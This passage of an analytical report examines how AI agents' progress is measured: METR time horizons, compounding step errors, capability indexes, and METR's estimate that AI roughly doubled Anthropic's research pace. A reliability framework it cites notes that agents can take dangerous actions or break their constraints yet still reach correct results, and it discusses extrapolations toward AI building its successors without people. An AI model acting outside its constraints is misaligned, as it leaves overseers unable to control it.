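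Naam estimated the long horizons in this comparison by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, into METR's hours. METR didn't measure them. Any error in the conversion would grow the further the estimates go beyond 16 hours, where METR had stopped trusting its own results. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no model could reach 80% on the whole collection. An 80% horizon is very sensitive to such tasks, so a gap of 33 or 41 times probably overstates how much worse agents do at real work.

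His claim about the rate of progress matters more here than the size of the gap. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extending METR's chart would predict. Slower growth would mean that agents' horizon on real work is falling further behind their horizon on METR's tasks, and that the acceleration on those tasks carries over only weakly to the research they are supposed to represent. But the comparison so far covers about four months, barely enough time for one doubling even at the fast rate.

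## Why steady gains in reliability can look like acceleration

A rising time horizon shows that agents can finish longer tasks, but not what has improved. Part of the increase may come from small gains in reliability, because an agent that makes slightly fewer mistakes per step can get much further through a long task before a mistake ruins it.

### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. It then completes *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*. Setting this to one half gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

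50% length = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

| Errors per step | 50% length (steps) | Steps gained since last row | Doublings since last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 34 | – | – |
| 1.5% | 46 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 1% | 69 | 23 | 0.6 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 69 | 1.0 |

In each row, the error rate falls by the same half a percentage point, but the number of steps rises by more than in the row before, both in absolute terms and as a percentage. If the cuts came at equal intervals, the doubling time for task length would shrink. Task length would then accelerate in the strict sense, even though the error rate fell at a constant speed.

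If the error rate instead falls by a constant percentage each month, the 50% length grows exponentially, but its growth rate stays constant. For small error rates, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. If errors halve every seven months, the length doubles every seven months.

METR's record looks more like a constant percentage fall in the error rate than a fall by equal amounts. If the error rate had fallen by equal amounts, each doubling in task length would have taken half as long as the one before, and the last of the eight doublings between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview would have taken 1/128 as long as the first. METR's doubling time since 2024 is only about half the long-run figure. Compounding can explain why small gains in reliability produce large gains in task length, but it can explain the shorter doubling time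 only if the error rate also started halving about twice as fast.

A new ability to catch mistakes could make the length of tasks agents can complete grow faster, even if their improvement on single steps didn't speed up. Suppose, for illustration, that every seven months agents halve both their rate of mistakes and the share of mistakes they fail to fix. The rate of unfixed mistakes then falls to a quarter every seven months, so task length doubles every three and a half months.

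The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that each doubling of task length requires a smaller gain in accuracy per step than the last. Going from 32 steps to 64 takes about one percentage point, and from 64 to 128 about half a point. Scores on a benchmark of short questions could therefore seem to level off while the length of task an agent can finish keeps doubling.

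### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Real models don't have a constant error rate, as Sinha and colleagues showed with a simple task. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so any failure was a mistake in carrying out the steps.

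Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance of an error-free run would not have fallen to 50% until about turn 69, so its accuracy must have dropped along the way.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors a history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with over 200 billion parameters also got worse when the history contained errors, but they stayed almost perfect when it was correct, so its length wasn't their main problem. In a similar finding, models corrected many of their failures in long conversations once their own earlier replies were removed.

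Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards them for completing the task correctly rather than for continuing the text in the most likely way. Another is that the harness removes their reasoning from earlier turns, so they work through each turn anew.

In a second test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one message with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,800 steps and Claude about one in 1,900. On that assumption, both models are right more than 99.9% of the time on a single step, but GPT-5 can do about five times as many steps before its overall accuracy falls below 80%.

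The running-total task exaggerates the effect of compounding because a single slip makes the final answer wrong, while a programming agent that makes a mistake often gets an error message and can try again. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world jobs.

### Ord's half-life model

METR measures task length in human working time, not steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, applied the same reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its 50% time horizon is then a half-life, like that of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks.

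The model explains why being able to do a day's work doesn't mean being able to do two. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has only a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. It also makes a prediction that METR's data can test:

80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon = ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the half-life model's prediction given the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 fits the model much worse. On METR's original tasks, its 80% horizon was 27 minutes and its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, a ratio of 0.09. The half-life model would have predicted an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

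| Time the task takes a person | Half-life model for Opus 4.5 | METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 43% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 30% |

Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, and better on long ones. This lengthens the wait for anyone who needs reliable work. If horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about a year under Ord's ratio, but by two years under Opus 4.5's.

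Ord had noticed a similar pattern in people. The human testers succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed testers of different ability.

### Error recovery or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton (2026) favours error recovery as an explanation and compares agents to large, long-lived mammals, which probably have better ways of correcting errors in their cells. On this view, an agent's failure rate may fall as a task goes on. Ord accepted that conclusion in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis.

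But a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same curve without recovery. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 32 hours on the rest. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 3.7 hours and its 80% horizon is about 42 minutes, a ratio of 0.19. The failure rate is constant on every task, but the overall success rate falls quickly at first, as the agent fails the hard tasks, and then slowly.

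Repeated runs show that the tasks do differ in this way. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, its runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if success had depended only on the task's length and chance.

The shape of METR's curve can't show which of the two explanations is right. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this for curves like that of Opus 4.5. Repeated runs can help here too. If the failure rate is constant during a task, an agent is as likely to succeed four times out of four on a one-hour task as once on a four-hour task of the same kind. The horizon for four successes out of four should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary one, however much the tasks differ. If the failure rate falls during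 a task, it should be shorter still. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

Zhao's own estimates support the same conclusion for the five strongest models in METR's older data. In the newer data, the evidence disappears when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. If longer tasks are harder throughout, the estimates could be the same even if agents don't get worse as they work. Zhao is the sole author and relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics and code, so the result needs an independent check. Still, METR's data now provide little support for the claim that agents become less likely to fail as they work.

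*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats the time a human needs for a task as a measure of its difficulty, like an opponent's strength in chess, rather than as the length of a chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of *H* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability *H* ÷ (*H* + *t*). The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is almost exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but far from the ratio for Opus 4.5. If this account is right, horizons grow because agents can solve harder problems, and compounding errors explain much less of the trend.

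### Equal multiples and unequal gains

Doubling the time a task takes people doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, then compared this with how long the task took people. Difficulty generally rose with human time but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

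The jump from GPT-4o's five minutes to o1's 40, at the start of the fast period, falls largely within this flat stretch, so the jump may mostly reflect tasks that were barely harder than the ones before.

However, Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't need converting into minutes. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly reproduce METR's chart. METR fits its curve to a model's results on tasks of every length, so the flat stretch has limited influence on the trend. The reanalysis makes individual horizons harder to interpret, especially those between 2 and 15 minutes, but the speed-up remains. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that longer tasks could contain more flat or steep stretches.

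The choice of measure makes a much bigger difference in a benchmark of AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, had models design experiments for eight machine-learning problems, while a fixed coding agent carried them out. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip. The researchers compared the models with the best human expert on each problem in two ways:

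| Measure | Doubling time before December 2025 | Doubling time since |
|---|---|---|
| How much less computing the model needs to reach the same score | 14 months | 3.0 months |
| How good the final result is, whatever computing it took | 14.6 months | 14.6 months |

The same runs show a sharp acceleration on one measure and none on the other. Diminishing returns are a likely reason. If an expert makes most of the progress in the first 10 hours and gains little in the remaining 30, a slightly better researcher might reach the expert's final score by hour 10. A small improvement in results would then correspond to using a quarter of the computing. That reduction matters to a company short of chips, but the three-month doubling time doesn't measure how fast the research itself gets better.

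### Paying for longer tasks

An agent's horizon can also grow because someone spends more on running it. METR intends its headline horizons to show the best a model can do, whatever the cost. Ord used a METR chart of performance against spending to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work they replace. At its most economical, o3 cost about $40 an hour, but at the limit of its ability, on tasks of about an hour and a half, it cost $350, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks.

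Ord concludes that rising spending explains part of the growth in horizons, and that the horizons of affordable agents will fall further behind those on the chart. The evidence for a widening gap is moderate at best, because it comes from a few models and the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates that may have been too high.

METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that includes cost, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and a person make the same amount of progress on a problem. The agent makes more progress on smaller budgets, and the person on larger ones. The definition depends on extra money helping agents less and less compared with people. Once that stops being true, no budget gives equal progress and the expenditure horizon is undefined.

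METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and estimates by a language model to calculate that people needed roughly 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1% improvement.

Six models then started from the record of March 2026, with up to $10,000 each for computing and model use over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, at $3,300, and achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%. GPT-5.5 came second, with a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly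 70% of the models' ideas but described most of them as "fiddling with knobs".

These dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human effort:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human progress is assumed to be 2.5 times cheaper, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by a factor of more than 27. The finding that newer models made real improvements where older ones made none is more robust, but it can't be used to calculate a growth rate because a rise from zero has no doubling time. The agents' contribution was also small compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the contest.

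The test probably made agents look more expensive than they need to be. They had constant access to 32 GPUs and ran many wasteful experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the cost in most runs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* notes that METR also left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. Jaffe and Sherburn report that Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, beat the human experts in TasteVal at about a thirtieth of their cost. The two results are compatible because TasteVal gave everyone a limited budget on new problems, while the speedrun began after two years of human optimisation.

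A longer horizon, such as the ability to finish a five-hour programming job, is useful whether the agent makes fewer mistakes, repairs more of them or solves harder problems. The cause matters more for predicting what comes next. A trend that depends on fewer errors can continue for as long as errors keep halving, but one that depends on higher spending loses its practical value when agents cost more than people.

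### Measuring reliability separately

A 50% success rate can describe two different agents. The first solves the same half of the tasks every time and always fails the rest. The second has an even chance of solving each task. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent but has to check everything the second one does.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates them with a consistency score. An evaluator runs each task several times, calculates the success rate *p* for that task and averages this quantity over all tasks:

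consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

The agent with predictable successes and failures scores 1, and the one with an even chance of success on every task scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. The framework's three other parts are robustness, which includes how much accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail; predictability, which concerns whether its confidence matches its results; and safety, which includes how often it stays within its constraints. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability for agents that keep memories or act on outside systems. It also recommends examining the whole run, because an agent can take dangerous actions and still reach a correct final result.

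On METR tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always solved about a third and never solved another third, which gives a consistency of at least 0.67 whatever its results on the rest. If its failures had come only from random slips, equally likely on every task of that length, its consistency would have been close to zero. Many of its failures therefore look like missing abilities rather than bad luck, and running it again on those tasks would probably not help.

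## Capability indexes and the measured speed-up at Anthropic

METR's time horizon relies on one collection of tasks, so a fault in that collection can distort the whole trend. A capability index reduces this risk by combining many tests into one score per model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, by Todd's count, and progress on it sped up in 2024. In November 2026, METR used Anthropic's own version, AECI, to estimate that the company's progress had sped up again since October 2025.

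### How models that took different tests share a scale

Models from different years have rarely taken the same tests, so a plain average would reward a model for having taken easy ones. ECI avoids this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, with a curve of this form:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*s* × (ability − difficulty)))

Here *s* is how sharply a benchmark's scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities, difficulties and values of *s* that best reproduce all the known scores.

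Suppose *s* is 0.2 for three benchmarks. An old model scores 90% on the first and 50% on the second, while a new model scores 90% on the second and 50% on the third. A score of 90% puts a model 11 points above a benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is 11 points above the old one. The curve also predicts that the old model would score 10% on the third benchmark, which it never took.

METR's curve has the same shape, but METR bases a task's difficulty on how long humans take to do it, while ECI infers difficulty from the models' scores. The ECI scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI fixes it by setting the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the 20-point gap doesn't mean GPT-5 is 15% better. An extra point has a constant effect only on the odds of success, which it multiplies by 1.22 in the example.

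A steeper slope on ECI therefore means that the odds of passing a given test are multiplying faster. It means a shorter doubling time for task length only if every doubling is worth the same number of points. If that were so, 90% faster growth would shorten the doubling time from seven months to 3.7. But METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI, so a model's time horizon can grow a lot in that range while the model gains few points.

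Two attempts to convert Claude Mythos Preview's index score into a time horizon show how loosely the two measures are linked. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* turned the model's jump on the index into 2.86 doublings, which would have raised the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 to 87 hours. Todd expected about 40 hours, or one and a half doublings from the uncorrected 14-hour figure he used for Opus 4.6. METR could establish from its tasks only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, which is consistent with both estimates.

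### The bend in 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores and got the best fit when the lines met in April 2024. From then until December 2025, the record rose by about 15 points a year. That was 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of a little under 8 points a year.

The bend alone would be weak evidence, because two segments always fit at least as well as one. Epoch AI's comparison of rival curves supports it, since separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models usually fitted best. Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the bend. April is several months before OpenAI released o1, so the date is probably approximate.

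The pace among public models has since been roughly steady. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, 13 months after GPT-5 reached 150, which is a rate of about 16 points a year. So few models have set records that the difference between 14 and 16 is not evidence of a second change in the trend.

### A jump on Anthropic's own index

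AECI seems to use a larger set of internal benchmarks. Todd couldn't get a clear explanation of how it differs from ECI, Epoch AI's index, but his best guess is that AECI contains more programming and agentic tasks, while the top models' ECI scores differ more because of mathematics. The two scales also don't quite match, because Anthropic reportedly assigned the score of 130 to the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original.

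When Mythos Preview appeared in spring 2026, it looked like about six months of progress in two months on AECI, but outside estimates put it on the existing trend on ECI. A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic data, since the ECI estimate was converted from the AECI score. The results can both be right, because Anthropic had been behind on ECI, and a company that catches up with the record moves ahead of its own past trend without changing the industry's.

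Todd's post considers three other explanations. Anthropic might have trained Mythos Preview with an unusually large amount of computing power, which would fit its price of about five times the previous model's. The model might have learned general skills that make long tasks of all kinds easier. Or AI might already have been making Anthropic's researchers much faster. At the time, Todd thought the most plausible explanations were a fluke or catching up, and a one-time increase in computing power. His reader doubted the idea of general skills, because learning to finish tasks that take several weeks doesn't make a junior programmer able to lead a project that takes several years.

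The next release, Claude Opus 4.7, didn't continue the jump. In its system card, Anthropic reported that the scores of its earlier models had risen by about 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend, but Opus 4.7, a less capable model, was only one point above it.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for the computing used for training in many areas, records of gains in algorithmic efficiency, spending on agents, and internal surveys. They held about 15 interviews and met frequently with two Anthropic specialists in measuring research speed. Anthropic withheld some items it considered too sensitive.

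METR published two estimates on 5 November that are easy to confuse:

| Estimate | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with earlier | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks in October 2026, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | about 2 times | 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The first is calculated from scores, while the second is a judgment that also draws on the interviews and internal data. Most of the METR staff on the project came to share that judgment, though they still disagreed among themselves. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas explains the ratio with invented numbers: if the index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, the pace has doubled. He adds that other choices of method would move the estimate outside the published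 interval.

The comparison period starts just before Epoch AI's bend of April 2024, so the speed-up at Anthropic is in addition to the faster pace that followed the bend, unless Anthropic was slow to benefit from it. METR says the change may be overestimated for this reason, because there is reason to think that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually low. Some of the doubling would then be Anthropic catching up.

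### One step or a steeper line

The estimate depends heavily on models that outsiders have never used. Their training ended between July and October 2026, and the Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, concedes that someone who looks only at public models can explain them with a one-time jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the internal models rule that explanation out.

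A step and a steeper line have different consequences. A step leaves the following years as slow as before, while on a steeper line the gap keeps growing. Anthropic's figures from the spring give a rough idea of how much a step could explain:

| Growth over one year | AECI points | Compared with the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate continues | 13.6 | 1.0 |
| Old rate plus the jump at Mythos Preview | 19.4 | 1.4 |
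| Pace METR estimated | 25.8 | 1.9 |

The last row requires another 6.4 points, which would have to come from other models. But the jump could account for more than the second row suggests. A straight line fitted through evenly spaced models, with this jump in the middle of the year, would be about 1.6 times as steep as the old one, even if the old pace returned right after the jump. The internal models matter because they come after the jump, and if their scores keep rising faster than the old line, the jump alone can't explain the speed-up.

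According to Infobae, the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, takes this to mean that the acceleration is visible only inside the companies. That could also explain why ECI shows no acceleration. If so, Epoch AI's trend for public models should steepen after Anthropic releases models this strong.

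### What could have caused it

The computing power used for training had been growing for years, so progress would speed up only if that growth became faster or something else changed. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. This weakens Todd's suggestion as an explanation for the whole year, although a single model such as Mythos Preview could still have used an unusually large share of the computing power. METR had considered a large speed-up unlikely because returns diminish and progress depends on computing power, so other inputs would have had to grow by a remarkable amount.

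Infobae reports METR's rough estimate that AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. That is a share of the increase in pace, not of the research itself. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would be responsible for 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI would be making the company about 1.6 times as fast. METR is much more confident that AI contributed most of the speed-up by October 2026 than it is about the exact share, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's methods, training data and organisation could all have changed over the same months.

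People still direct the research. Staff told METR that most of the benefit came from AI assistance and less from fully independent AI contributions, though METR saw some signs that this would soon change. The speed-up is therefore much stronger evidence that agents have become more useful to researchers than that they can do research by themselves.

### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report far larger effects than METR does. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

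Computing explains part of that difference. A researcher who writes an experiment in a tenth of the time may still wait just as long for it to run. Todd passes on an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that Mythos Preview made researchers 1.6 times as productive, and calculates that overall progress would then speed up by about 1.2 times. A simple formula reproduces that pair of figures:

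overall pace = productivity^0.39

It can be applied to what the staff themselves reported, though only as an illustration:

| Model | Productivity according to staff | Overall pace from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 (median) | 1.3 |
| Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) | 1.7 |
| Mythos 5 | about 6 | 2.0 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 | 2.6 |

The second row is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that a fourfold gain in productivity would less than double its progress. Even the claim of 12 times is therefore not wildly inconsistent with METR's result. But the formula doesn't make the polls reliable if people misjudge their own speed, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

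METR (2026) had raised similar objections in May to a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, citing its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In one such survey, Anthropic asked only 18 researchers about Mythos Preview, and one of them thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, summarised in *Featured Research*, found a median self-reported gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work, and METR doubted the size of that gain too.

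Code output is a less subjective measure, but it is hard to infer research productivity from it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic models, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues disagree with the argument, and Claude had checked the mathematics but no second person had. The argument also assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. The GitHub study gives good reason to doubt this, because it found that lines of code grew far more than releases.

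### Evidence that readers can't check

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Under their agreement, METR could publish its conclusions freely, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information behind them. METR could then disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In the summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reposts in German, METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

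Outsiders can check part of the trend because Anthropic's system cards give AECI results for released models. They have no comparable way to check the 80% attribution or the finding that the computing used for training didn't grow faster. METR also found several plausible interpretations for much of the redacted evidence, and researchers at both organizations are unsure how to combine it. Publishing all of it might therefore have led to disagreement about what it shows.

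Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied on the day of publication. In his statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up the company's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them would show other companies how to go faster, worsening the risks METR is worried about.

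That is a reasonable argument for hiding techniques, but it is less persuasive for broad quantities, such as how fast training compute grew. Those would help readers judge the conclusion without showing a rival how to build anything. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and evidence of rapid progress could attract investors. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

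A separate arrangement could make later assessments more open. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October, six METR employees have had access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. They can publish without prior approval, and redactions are limited to areas such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

### Anthropic's own figures

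Anthropic had described a smaller effect in August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's risk report that month said AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without it. Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Later estimates were 1.7 times in the Haiku 5.5 card and 1.9 times from METR.

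Together, these numbers don't show that the pace itself is climbing, because they include different models and sometimes compare different things. Even for the same month, comparing Anthropic's pace with its historical pace gives a different answer from comparing it with the pace it would have without AI. If the current pace is 1.9 times the historical one and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic is only 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI.

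The choice of comparison matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety measures to what its models can do. A forum post, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, quotes the policy's criterion as a doubling of the rate of progress from before AI assistance. The August risk report showed accelerating growth that was still below that level. Ajeya Cotra of METR now thinks Anthropic has passed the threshold, based on METR's findings and the text of the policy. The AECI result alone can't establish this, because its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values below two.

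METR also reviewed the public and private versions of the August report. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would provide its own analysis in the weeks after METR's publication, including where the company stands under its policy.

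### Will the pace keep rising?

Mowshowitz was less surprised by METR's result than by how many people hadn't expected it. Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz says a naive extrapolation puts us less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, but that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. In the spring, Todd thought AI's help was too small to explain Mythos Preview. He has since extrapolated Anthropic's internal data to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027.

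Extrapolating the pace is much riskier than extrapolating the index. METR's comparison gives only an earlier rate and a later one, so it can be used to estimate one change but not to tell whether the rate is still rising. Whether it keeps rising depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next. For example, if the first round of AI assistance adds 90% of the original pace and each later round adds half as much as the one before, the pace levels off at 2.8 times the original. If every round adds as much as the last, the pace keeps rising until something else runs short.

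METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data for the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its view changed several times during the assessment as new information arrived. METR also lists reasons why it may be underestimating the acceleration, including signs that some growth rates have recently risen further and that AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. However, AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, and Naam's comparison with company data suggests that progress on real research tasks may be much slower.

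### Looking for more discoveries

If AI research is moving twice as fast at one company, faster progress might eventually show up in results that nobody designed as a test. In an August 2026 note on METR's list of research updates, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examine public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models have raised the rate of discovery. These records don't depend on a choice of benchmarks, and a company can't easily train a model to do well on them unless the model discovers something.

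Counts of discoveries can also mislead. The number of reported software flaws can rise because more people are looking, even if each search finds no more than before. In other fields the easy discoveries run out, as they probably had in the NanoGPT speedrun after two years of contributions. Researchers might then have to work faster to keep improvements coming at the old rate, so agents could be getting more capable even if the rate of discovery stayed constant. A rise in several fields at once would be hard to attribute to a gap that one company had closed.

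## Freelance projects, office software and research inside AI companies

Most of the evidence that agents are improving faster comes from tasks that a program can score, and METR's assessment of Anthropic relies heavily on an index of such tasks. Freelance projects, office work and research inside AI companies include many jobs that people wanted done whether or not the result was easy to score. Agents do much worse on this work than their time horizons suggest. It is harder to tell whether they are also improving more slowly.

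### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 projects that freelancers had completed in 23 categories of remote work. Each project consists of the brief, any accompanying files and the freelancer's finished work. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, and the average price was about $630. Much of the collection is design, animation, video, audio and architecture, and software makes up a smaller share than in most benchmarks.

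The agent receives the brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 2.1% | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.1% | 5 |
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 |
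| ChatGPT agent | 1.3% | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8% | 2 |

The top agent completed only four more projects than the bottom one, so the ranking means little. The low success rates are more informative. METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at about three and a half hours. That implies a success rate of roughly a quarter to a third on 11.5-hour tasks, depending on how steeply success falls with length, but GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the projects. Project length therefore explains only a small part of the failure.

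Nearly half of the failed projects were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete. Some agents delivered files that wouldn't open. Others delivered inconsistent work, such as a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Inconsistencies like this don't trigger an error message, so the agent has to notice them by looking at the result.

The pass mark also doesn't show improvement in work that still fails. Mazeika and colleagues also had evaluators compare agents' results in pairs, and used the comparisons to calculate chess-style ratings. Newer models generally rated higher than older ones, but all stayed well below the freelancers. All six agents date from 2025, so their automation rates are a baseline and can't be used to judge the models of late 2026.

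### Office software and partial credit

Work in office software is easier to score than a logo or an animation because a program can inspect the files and settings an agent leaves. The benchmark OSWorld tests agents on a computer desktop. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that tasks in the second version take more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the first, and that most now involve at least two applications or services. The second version hosts 31 websites of its own. According to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), it has 108 tasks, which take people a median of about 1.6 hours.

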